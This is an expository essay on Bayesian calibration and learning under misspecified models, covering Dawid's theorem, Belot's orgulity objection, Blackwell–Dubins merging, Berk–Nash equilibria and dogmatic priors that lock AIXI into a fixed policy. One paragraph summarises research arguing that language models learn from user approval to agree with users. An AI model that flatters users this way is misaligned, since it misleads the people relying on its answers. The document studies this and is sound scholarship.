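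Whether a Bayesian expects to be calibrated can depend on whether they get feedback. Suppose a quiz contestant thinks they are equally likely to be good at the quiz, and get 90% of their answers right, or bad at it, and get only half right. Their credence in each answer is then 0.7. If nobody reveals the answers until the end, the contestant can be sure that these credences will turn out to be miscalibrated over a long quiz, since about 90% or about 50% of the answers will be right. If they hear the result after each question, they soon learn which kind of contestant they are, and their credences move towards 0.9 or 0.5. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, conclude that a coherent person with feedback always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, and for events whose order makes no difference to their credences, they expect this only if they think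 the events are independent.

Long-range political forecasters are more like the contestant who has to wait. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave rosy ten-year scenarios a probability of 65%, when only 15% came true. A coherent pundit could have suspected such a result in advance, because one error of judgement might affect all the forecasts and could go uncorrected for ten years.

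### Adjusting forecasts after a bad record

Dawid argues that correcting a forecast to match your track record is incoherent, even when the correction seems sensible. Suppose you notice that it has rained on only 20% of the days to which you gave a 30% chance, and you are about to say 30% again. Saying 20% instead would give one event two probabilities, and coherence allows only one.

For the contestant who gets all the answers at the end, the two probabilities can rest on different evidence: 30% is their credence before looking at the record, and 20% is their credence afterwards. A forecaster with feedback can't explain the difference this way, because their 30% already takes the record into account. The contestant who hears each result also changes their forecasts, but by Bayes' rule, within a distribution that allowed from the start for their being bad at the quiz. Any further adjustment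 departs from that distribution.

Adjusting your forecasts may also achieve less than it seems to. Even if it now rains on 20% of the days you give a 20% chance of rain, your forecasts may still not match the frequencies on another test set, such as the days after a wet day.

Dawid takes the result as a reason to doubt coherence, not as a reason for forecasters to ignore bad records. Lasting miscalibration is a real possibility, and no realistic forecaster would be too sure of avoiding it, yet a coherent forecaster must give it a credence of zero. This conflicts with the version of Cromwell's rule that Dawid finds compelling, which reserves zero for possibilities we can safely ignore. He thinks forecasters should treat their own distributions like a computer program for diagnosis, relying on them while they work and changing them when their predictions conflict with the facts. He admits that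 this procedure is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better calibration.

In the comment printed with the paper, Kadane accepts the theorem but not the conclusion drawn from it. To Kadane, it doesn't seem unreasonable to believe that in the infinitely distant future you will have learned everything about tomorrow's rain except for some irreducible chance. No finite record determines a limit, so it is unclear which record should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated. And anyone who really has a distribution $Q$ has already decided how to respond to every possible record, which is why Kadane asks, "So why should I change anything now?"

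The argument about limits is weaker than it looks, because the theorem has a finite counterpart. The errors on the first $n$ days add up to a total with a variance of at most $n/4$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the forecaster's credence that the average forecast and the frequency of rain will differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is no more than

$$\frac{1}{4n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.1 over 1,000 days, this is 0.025. A forecaster can therefore choose a period in advance and treat a large error over that period as a warning, much as Dawid suggests.

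Kadane's argument that the forecaster has already decided how to respond is stronger, but it applies to an ideal agent. As Kadane points out, nobody could write out $Q$ in full, since they would have to foresee every future discovery in meteorology and decide how much each one would sway them. Real forecasters who change their method after a bad record may be answering a question they had never considered. This needn't be incoherent, because they had no earlier answer for the new one to contradict.

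### Weather that defeats a given forecaster

No $Q$ is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, as Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). Such a $Q$ would have made the forecaster's certainty harmless, and Dawid had thought it "doubtful, although not impossible". For any forecaster, we can describe a climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. If the forecast $x$ is 0.5 or less, the chance of rain is $x+0.5$, and if the forecast is higher, the chance is $1-x$. It then rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.8.

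In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot gives a simpler version, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. It snows if the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5, and otherwise it stays dry. The forecaster then fails even a very weak test, which Belot calls high-low calibration. This test divides the days into those with forecasts of at least 0.5 and those with lower forecasts. In each group that contains infinitely many days, the average forecast must match the frequency of snow.

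Such weather needn't be strange. Suppose a forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of snow, with a uniform prior over that chance. After $r$ snowy days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, as it was for the unfamiliar coin. Belot's rule then produces this weather:

| Day | Forecast probability of snow | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Dry |
| 2 | 0.33 | Snow |
| 3 | 0.50 | Dry |
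| 4 | 0.40 | Snow |
| 5 | 0.50 | Dry |
| 6 | 0.43 | Snow |

The weather alternates between dry and snowy days. Over a long period, the forecasts average about 0.5 and it snows on half the days, so the forecasts look calibrated when all the days are checked together. But it never snows when the forecast is 0.5, and always snows when the forecast is lower. Suppose the forecaster also has to decide whether to salt a road, and salting it needlessly is as bad as leaving it untreated in snow. Salting is then optimal when the forecast is 0.5 or above, if we break the tie at 0.5 in favour of salting. The forecaster therefore salts the road on every dry day and never on a snowy day, even though each decision is Bayes-optimal.

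This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster's prior gives endless alternation a probability of zero. But according to Belot, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails high-low calibration on uncountably many sequences, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." One way to get uncountably many is to let the weather follow Belot's rule except on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it can do anything. These free days are too rare to make the forecaster calibrated, and there are uncountably many ways to fill them in.

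Schervish also found uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting method fails. Dawid replied that these sequences must be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

Belot answers with a different notion of size, taken from topology. It can be explained with a game in which two players build an endless sequence of weather by taking turns adding a finite stretch of days. The first player wants the sequence to be in some set $A$, and the second wants to keep it out. If the second player can always win, $A$ is "meagre", and mathematicians often call the sequences outside a meagre set typical.

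Let $A$ be the set of sequences on which a given forecaster is high-low calibrated. On each turn, the second player chooses snow when the forecast is below 0.5 and dry weather otherwise, until it has snowed at least 0.25 more often than forecast on the low-forecast days or at least 0.25 less often on the high-forecast days. The first player can delay this but can't prevent it. After 100 dry low-forecast days, for example, 300 snowy ones are enough. At least one of the two errors therefore recurs forever, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the resulting sequence. Hence $A$ is meagre, and failure is typical. The result extends to all computable forecasters at once, because there are only countably many of them and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre.

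### Is the forecaster's certainty arrogant?

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turns this kind of result into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) He discusses a related theorem by Joseph Doob. If the whole sequence would settle whether a hypothesis is true, a Bayesian is certain that their credence in it will tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.

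For some problems this certainty seems reasonable. If you want to find a coin's bias and your prior covers every possible bias, you will almost surely find it, whatever it is. But you might instead want to know whether a sequence of snowy and dry days will eventually repeat the same pattern forever. If you are open-minded, then whatever you have seen so far, some further data would raise your credence above a half and other data would lower it below a half. The second player in the game can keep alternating between the two kinds of data, so on typical sequences your credence never settles. Yet you must be as certain of success here as with the coin. Belot objects that Bayesianism makes this arrogance compulsory, and considers his objection related to Dawid's worry but sharper.

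Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that topological typicality defeats itself as a standard for credences, because it demands extreme opinions of its own. In the game, the second player can add snowy days until it has snowed on 99% of days so far, and on the next turn add dry days until the figure is 1%. On a typical sequence, then, the running frequency of snow swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Someone who gave zero credence to every meagre set would have to be certain of this before seeing any data.

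Belot's theorem doesn't show that failure is likely. The sequences on which a coin lands heads half the time in the long run form a meagre set too, but a fair coin produces one of them with probability one. If snow is as random as a fair coin, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day will be calibrated with probability one, even though the theorem also applies to this forecaster.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that Cisewski and colleagues attack a stronger claim than Belot makes. In their reading, Belot objects only that Bayesianism forbids people to doubt that they will reach the truth, and doesn't claim that they must doubt it. They compare this with de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number. It seems permissible to think such a lottery is fair, but ordinary probability theory rules this out. The tickets' probabilities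 must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to 0 if each were zero and to more than 1 if each were positive.

The obstacle is countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. De Finetti required this only for finite lists. *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2016) answers Belot's objection by likewise dropping the requirement for infinite lists, since the convergence theorem also relies on it. Without it, Bayesians can allow an agent to doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart strengthen this reply by proving that, if countable additivity isn't required, any credences about finite stretches of weather can be combined with a credence of 1 in every topologically typical set.

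The drawback of this modesty is that it may make no practical difference. Two agents could agree on the probability of every finite stretch of weather, and so make the same forecasts and decisions each day, while one is sure that the frequency of snow will converge to a limit and the other is sure that it won't.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that some of these "modest" agents also become certain of falsehoods. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to an ordinary prior and 0.1 to one of Nielsen and Stewart's finitely additive priors. The agent has a credence of 0.1 that the frequency of snow will swing between 0 and 1 forever. On every sequence except one, this credence falls to exactly zero after finitely many days and stays there, even if the frequency keeps swinging. The agent therefore starts with a credence of 0.1 that it will become certain of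 a falsehood. Once that happens, it can't tell this certainty from a justified one, and acts on it in the same way. Gong and colleagues conclude that such an agent isn't modest in any ordinary sense.

Another reply keeps countable additivity. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears if we consider what an agent can learn from a large but finite number of observations. For calibration, the finite bound requires a coherent forecaster to have a credence of at least 0.975, but not certainty, in being within 0.1 of the observed frequency over the first 1,000 days.

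This answers the charge of certainty better than the charge of overconfidence. The bound of 0.975 holds for every coherent forecaster, however badly their prior fits the climate. Giving up countable additivity doesn't lower it, because 1,000 days allow only finitely many records of snow and dry weather. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot continues to object that Bayesians can't be humble where failure is typical. But he accepts that this is no special problem for a practical statistician, who can use Bayesian methods without claiming that rationality requires this confidence.

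### Calibration without a belief about the weather

A forecaster can also be calibrated without any beliefs about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost sure of becoming calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. The forecaster needs to know only the past forecasts and the past weather.

Foster and Vohra measure failure by the calibration score, which is the squared difference between each forecast value and the frequency of snow on the days it was used, averaged over all the days. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster must choose each forecast from the values $0, 1/k, 2/k,\dots,1$, and an opponent chooses the weather to make the score as high as possible.

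Suppose first that the opponent must announce a strategy, possibly randomised, in advance. The forecaster can then work out the true probability of snow each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. This is Dawid's situation with a forecaster whose beliefs are correct, and a similar martingale argument shows that the expected score will be at most $1/k$ if the game is long enough. By the minimax theorem for games of this kind, the forecaster can guarantee the same bound without the announcement, so there must be a single randomised method that achieves it against every opponent. For forecasts in steps of 0.01, this version of the argument needs many more than a million days.

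One method of this kind sorts forecasts into bands. Suppose that on days with a forecast between 0.4 and 0.5, it has snowed 8 more times than a frequency of 0.5 would give, and on days with a forecast between 0.5 and 0.6, 8 fewer times. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to decide which band to use next. If it snows, either the first band's error grows to 8.5 or the second's shrinks to 7.5. If it stays dry, either the first's shrinks to 7.5 or the second's grows to 8.5. In both cases, the expected total error stays at 16 while the number of days grows, so the expected error per day falls. When the two errors differ, the forecaster uses the band with the smaller error more often. If the frequency of snow in some band already falls within that band, the forecaster uses that one.

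The coin toss defeats Foster and Vohra's opponent because the opponent must choose the day's weather before the coin lands, though they may know the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts. An opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the weather can still make it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Belot adds that tossing a coin to choose between ordinary forecasting methods doesn't help if the opponent sees the resulting probability.

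A forecaster can pass harder tests in the same way. If snowy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall but fails on the days after snow. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to every set of days that a computer program could select using past weather, and to countably many ranges of forecasts within each set. Sandroni also proved a more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has a 95% chance of passing such a test, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also have a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

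These random forecasts become calibrated on every sequence, but they aren't anyone's credences. The Brier score is proper, so a forecaster who can report any number expects a better score from reporting their credence than from randomising. No belief about the weather therefore makes the random forecasts Bayes-optimal under the Brier score.

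## When learning corrects the belief and when it does not

A coherent forecaster is certain that their forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run, however the weather actually behaves. Some forecasters are right about this, because their prior gives the true process enough weight for them to learn it from the evidence. Others become more confident in something false as the evidence grows, or make choices that keep them from seeing the evidence that would correct them.

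### The favourable case

Suppose a forecaster has a list of hypotheses about the weather, and one of them is the true process $D$. If the prior gives $D$ a weight of $w$, the forecaster's overall distribution is a mixture,

$$Q=wD+(1-w)R,$$

where $R$ combines all the false hypotheses. The forecaster then gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability, so anything that could really happen has a positive probability under $Q$. Mathematicians describe this by saying that $D$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.

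David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for learning. With probability one under $D$, the largest gap between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones, over all events in the whole future, shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves this using the ratio of the probability that $D$ gives to the data so far to the probability that $Q$ gives to them. This ratio converges to a positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, new data barely change it, so $D$ and $Q$ must be making nearly the same predictions.

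In the mixture case, we can also limit the number of bad forecasts. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from a true probability $p$ count against a forecast $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The expected relative entropy, summed over all days, is at most $\ln(1/w)$, because the ratio in the proof never exceeds $1/w$. Each day's relative entropy is at least $2(p-q)^2$, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is 0.01, this bound is about 2.3, and the expected number of days on which the forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 230, however long the series lasts.

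Absolute continuity also guarantees that the forecaster will be calibrated in the long run, as they expect. By Dawid's theorem, lasting miscalibration has probability zero under $Q$, and absolute continuity means that anything with probability zero under $Q$ also has a true probability of zero.

The Blackwell–Dubins condition isn't always necessary for learning. In QuantEcon's example, two people watch the same coin, whose true chance of heads is 0.65. One starts with a credence of 0.11 in heads and the other with 0.89, and both spread their priors over every possible bias. Both priors give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the theorem doesn't apply. Both people still learn the bias, because the observed frequency eventually outweighs their priors. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, their credences in heads on the next toss are about 0.635 and 0.647. They still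 disagree by 0.23 about some events in the infinite future, such as whether the long-run frequency will be above a certain value.

### What the agent has to take for granted

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, argue that absolute continuity is very demanding, even though it looks like simple open-mindedness. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair and another is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give a positive probability to every finite series of tosses, so neither seems closed-minded, yet they will never agree. If they bet on every toss, with the first person paying the second 9 on heads and receiving 11 on tails, each expects to gain 1 per toss. Each is also certain of gaining 1 per toss on average in the long run, an outcome that the other considers impossible.

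Miller and Sanchirico prove the Blackwell–Dubins theorem by generalising this example. If two people keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount, they can keep making bets that both expect to win, so they must disagree about which long-run averages are possible. The theorem assumes absolute continuity, which rules out that disagreement. In their view, this is why the theorem seems to derive so much from Bayes' rule. A prior over infinite sequences is equivalent to a list of forecasts, one for each possible history, and Bayes' rule alone does not make two such lists similar for long histories.

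The agent can't check from its own credences whether its prior meets the condition. An agent that divides all its credence among a set of hypotheses is sure that one of them is true. It will therefore calculate that it is certain to learn the truth, even if the truth is not among them. The calibration guarantee in *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, a post on a statistics blog, likewise holds only if the data come from the model.

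We also have a reason to expect the agent's hypotheses to leave out the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory called infra-Bayesianism, argues that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. The real world contains the agent, so an exact description of the world would have to be more complex than the agent.

A reader of that post objects that learning doesn't always require the agent to compute its hypotheses. Suppose the agent must learn which of two functions it is dealing with. One gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can tell them apart by trying a network where every point is connected to every other,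 since the first function gives the number of points and the second gives 1. The reply in the comments is that such cases are contrived, and that a set of hypotheses that people could specify and an agent could feasibly learn is very unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

If the prior gives no weight to the true process, Bayes' rule still shifts the agent's credence among the processes it considers possible. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, but an agent considers only 0.3 and 0.8 possible and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Before every toss, someone offers it a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 on heads.

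| Hypothesis about the chance of heads | Relative entropy from the true chance | Bayes-optimal action if certain of it | True average gain per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.192 | Refuse the ticket | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | Buy the ticket | −0.1 |

The agent becomes certain of the hypothesis with the lower relative entropy. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 8/3, and each tail multiplies them by 2/7. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 6,200 to 1. From then on the agent buys every ticket, expecting to gain 0.1 on each, but loses 0.1 on average.

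A long record doesn't correct the belief if the agent considers only two chances of heads, 0.8 and 0.3, and the true chance is neither. A result of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 16 standard deviations from what the agent would expect if the chance were 0.8, and about 21 from what it would expect if the chance were 0.3. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the agent started with, so the result makes the agent more confident in 0.8, even though 0.8 fits the record badly.

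If the agent had become certain that the chance of heads was 0.3, its belief would have fitted the data worse, but it would have avoided the loss. The ticket is worth buying only if the chance of heads is above 0.7, and both 0.3 and the true chance are below that threshold. Relative entropy does not depend on the threshold. The two hypotheses fit equally well when the true chance is about 0.56, so if the true chance is between 0.56 and 0.7, the agent learns to make a losing bet.

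In *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, Massari and Newton (2026) propose that an agent in this position should choose beliefs by a weighted average of their accuracy and the payoffs they actually lead to, rather than by fit alone. In their coin example, the true chance of heads is 0.7, but Bob considers only 0.45 and 0.9 possible. He earns a dollar for each correct guess. The relative entropy from the true chance is 0.127 for 0.45 and 0.154 for 0.9, so Bob becomes certain of 0.45, the closer fit. He then always guesses tails and earns an average of $0.30 per toss. If he had become certain of 0.9, he would have always guessed heads and earned $0.70.

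Alice considers the same two hypotheses but scores each by what someone who believed it would have earned. If the tosses are heads, tails, tails, someone who believed 0.45 would have earned 0, 1 and 1. Over time Alice becomes certain of 0.9, and earns as much as someone who knows the coin's true bias. In this example, giving payoffs about 6% of the weight and accuracy the rest is enough to get this result.

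Massari and Newton add that evolution favours people like Alice, because beliefs that lead to higher payoffs spread through a population. But a false belief that works well for one decision can work badly for another, as it did for the physician and the surgeon. If the decisions change, Alice has to learn again which false belief to hold, whereas an accurate belief would work for all of them.

### When the agent's actions shape its evidence

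The agent's actions don't affect how the coin lands, but a shop that sets a price also determines what it will learn about demand. When actions affect what the agent learns, the best-fitting belief depends on the action, and the best action depends on the belief.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the points where such a process can come to rest. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium has two parts:

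- The action is optimal by the agent's belief.
- The belief has the lowest relative entropy among those the agent allows, given the data that the action produces.

An agent in such an equilibrium acts Bayes-optimally and has no reason to change its beliefs, but its action may be much worse than the best one available.

Learning doesn't always converge. In an example by the economist Yaw Nyarko, which Massari and Newton discuss, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True demand at price $x$ is $42-4x$, plus noise, so revenue averages 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist knows that demand is a straight line but considers only a limited range of lines, which excludes the true one. After charging 2 for a while, it comes to believe that demand is $40-3x$. This is right at a price of 2 but implies that a price of 10 would bring in 100, so the monopolist raises its price. The data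 at the high price then lead it to believe in a different line, under which 2 is better, so it lowers the price again.

Even if an agent never settles on one action, the proportions in which it takes its actions may converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that an agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the mix of actions it has taken so far. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) proves that for an agent that chooses between two actions and ignores the future, the proportions almost always converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. With three or more actions, they may not. In equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices because it thinks they bring in equal revenue, although one brings in more than three times as much as the other.

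An agent can also get stuck with a false belief when its prior covers the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) considers a firm that knows its sales are $\alpha+\beta x$ plus noise, where $x$ is its advertising effort, but doesn't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Effort costs $x^2/2$, so the best choice is $x=\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10, but the firm believes that average sales are $35+5x$. It therefore chooses an effort of 5 and expects sales of 60. True average sales at that effort are also $10+10\times5=60$, so the firm has no reason to revise its belief. It earns 47.5 on average after costs, but would earn 60 with an effort of 10.

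The firm's forecasts are calibrated, yet its regret is 12.5 in every period. Data at an effort of 5 fit both lines equally well, because the lines cross there. To learn the slope, the firm has to vary its effort, and each choice adds information about the slope in proportion to the square of its distance from the average of past choices. As the firm's beliefs settle, its choices vary less, so it learns even less about the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the firm's rule responds smoothly to its beliefs, its belief about the slope almost surely settles on a wrong value, though the theorem doesn't imply that the error will be as large as in this example.

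Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that a firm that cares about future profits but discounts them, however slightly, won't necessarily experiment until it finds the true slope. Once its beliefs are precise enough, another experiment costs more than the information is worth. When their conditions hold for almost every possible truth, the firm knows from the start that it won't learn the true slope by following its optimal plan. The plan is still Bayes-optimal because the firm doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

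Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same framework to language models. They argue that a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy learns from users' approval that agreeing with them is best, and its agreement then produces more data that fit this belief. They conclude that changing the rewards may not be enough, and that designers should change which beliefs the model can hold. To show that this explanation is right for a particular model, researchers would need evidence of the model's beliefs besides the behaviour they want to explain, since almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some belief.

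### Crediting the wrong action

Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, study agents who misjudge the delay between an action and its result, like football fans who credit the current manager with the previous manager's work. They prove that such an agent may take the best action in a share of periods arbitrarily close to zero, even though its prior includes the true effects of each action and every outcome carries information about those effects.

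In their simplest example, each outcome depends on the previous period's action, but the agent thinks it depends on the current one. The agent has two actions, left and right, and two outcomes, A and B, are common. Only a rare third outcome gives any reward, and left makes it twice as likely as right does.

| Hypothesis | Common outcomes | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Almost always B after left, almost always A after right | Left |
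| First rival | A about 2/3 of the time after either action | Left |
| Second rival | B about 2/3 of the time after either action | Right |

Suppose the agent starts with little credence in the true hypothesis and splits the rest almost evenly between the two rivals. It chooses left and sees B, which favours the second rival, so it switches to right. The next outcome is B again because it depends on the earlier choice of left, but the agent attributes it to right. If the true hypothesis gives B a probability of only 0.001 after right, the agent treats this one outcome as strong evidence against that hypothesis. The agent then sees A, which favours the first rival, and eventually switches back to left.

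If we ignore the rare outcome, the agent chooses each action three times in a row. The three outcomes in each run together have a probability of about 0.001 under the truth, as the agent interprets it, and of 0.07 or 0.15 under the rivals. Each run therefore lowers the odds of the truth against either rival by a factor of more than 70. The agent chooses left only about half the time. Li and Pei's general theorem uses other examples, in which that share is close to zero.

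The mistake does harm only because the agent keeps switching actions. If it always chose the same action, it wouldn't matter which period's action it credited, and it would learn the truth. So the agent can't settle permanently on the wrong action.

### A prior that obedience never tests

AIXI is an idealised agent, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but researchers have used it as a model of perfect general intelligence. Its prior would seem the best candidate for avoiding the problems described so far, because it rules out no computable environment.

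Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can still behave terribly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it.

They start from an ordinary universal prior, $\xi$, and add an environment $\nu$ that is identical to what $\xi$ predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent deviates, the reward falls to 0 and stays there forever. The dogmatic prior is

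$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and we scale the weights to add up to 1, the agent has a credence of about 0.99 in $\nu$ and 0.01 in $\xi$.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from following the policy. If it deviates, it expects 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its overall expected average from deviating is at most about 0.01. Following the policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, even if a different action would in fact bring a reward of 1 at every step.

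As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so its credence in the punishment stays at 0.99 however much it observes. It would disobey only if it came to expect almost no reward from obeying.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the dogmatic AIXI agent follows a policy that gets every third digit right and the others wrong, it earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Yet its estimate of how much its own policy will earn converges to the true value. Like the advertising firm's, its errors concern only actions it doesn't take.

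The result applies to Bayesian agents in general, not only to AIXI. An exception is a patient agent in a world where it can always return to any earlier situation. No mistake is permanent there, and the agent's performance approaches the best possible.

The choice of universal prior matters much less for pure prediction than for action. These priors give more weight to environments that a short program can describe, so they depend on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when predicting a computable sequence. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter show that no similar limit exists for AIXI.

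This also affects a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as its expected reward in each environment, averaged over a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

The sum runs over all computable environments, $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ in the prior, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in $\nu$. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the test. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent can, and if the test's prior is chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest score.

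It is just as easy to choose a test on which a given AIXI scores badly. Suppose this AIXI's first action is to press a red button. The test's prior can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where pressing the red button first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

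Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't require choosing a prior. It is admissibility with environments in place of states. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for each policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does. Wald's complete class theorem, by contrast, does exclude some rules, such as treating only patients who test negative.

We can't rule out the dogmatic prior just by requiring that a natural reference machine be able to imitate a standard one with a short program. The machine behind that prior can do this with only seven extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. We would also have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

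### Adding exploration

The most direct way to correct an untested belief is to test it. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores more than its expected reward would justify. In any computable environment and with any reference machine, the average gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to it tends to zero.

For its extra exploration, BayesExp has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. By the dogmatic agent's own credences, giving up an expected 0.3 to gain at most 0.01 is a terrible decision, and if the punishment is real, the agent can never undo it. The guarantee doesn't prevent this. It compares the agent only with the best it could still do, so an agent in an inescapable trap meets it easily.

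Exploration also can't help if the agent already has the evidence but lacks the right hypothesis. The bettor that considers only the values 0.3 and 0.8 sees every toss whether or not it buys a ticket, so buying one gives it no extra evidence.

### Checking the model against the data

That bettor needs to question the whole list of hypotheses. In a posterior predictive check, a statistician simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If the chance of heads were 0.8, about 95% of simulated series of 1,000 tosses would have between 775 and 825 heads. The real series has 600, so the model is clearly wrong. If the statistician replaces it with a uniform prior over every possible bias, the credence in heads on the next toss becomes about 0.6, and the ticket at 0.7 is no longer worth buying. A reader commenting under *gneiting on calibration and sharpness* (2019)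 says statisticians have to fall back on such checks because they rarely assume their models are correct.

Checking a model goes beyond Bayes' rule because the statistician must be willing to give up beliefs that the prior treated as certain. The statistician must also choose what to check, since a model can match the overall frequency of heads in an alternating sequence and still mispredict the tosses that follow a head. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a harder case for a model with a uniform prior over every possible bias, a sequence of one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The model's credence in heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each run it assigns the higher probability to the outcome that won't appear in the next run.

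Checks can also mislead when an agent's choices determine which data it has. In *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026), a non-Bayesian entrepreneur compares past estimates of projects' revenue with their actual revenue, but has records only for the projects she chose. Suppose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each project costs 0.4. Half the estimates are exactly right and half are random numbers from the same range, so the estimates are correct on average over all projects.

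The entrepreneur chooses projects with high estimates, and these tend to disappoint. She concludes that estimates are too high by a constant amount and subtracts that amount from every new one, so she chooses fewer projects. In the long run, she subtracts 0.13 and accepts only projects with estimates above 0.53. A Bayesian who knew how the estimates arise would accept any project with an estimate above 0.3. The entrepreneur's correction matches her records exactly, but she keeps turning down projects that would be profitable on average.

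No check on past data would help the advertising firm or the dogmatic agent either, since their predictions about what they observe are correct.

### Preparing for the worst in a set of priors

The bettor could also judge each action by its worst case over a set of priors, like the cautious agent with the unfamiliar coin. Suppose the bettor thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. In the worst case the ticket is worth 0.5, so the bettor refuses to pay 0.7 and avoids the loss. But if the chance is really 0.8, the bettor misses an average gain of 0.1 per toss. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) analyses a related approach, in which people use several models but fear that none is correct, so they also consider alternatives outside their set.

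Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, applies this idea to agents that learn. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

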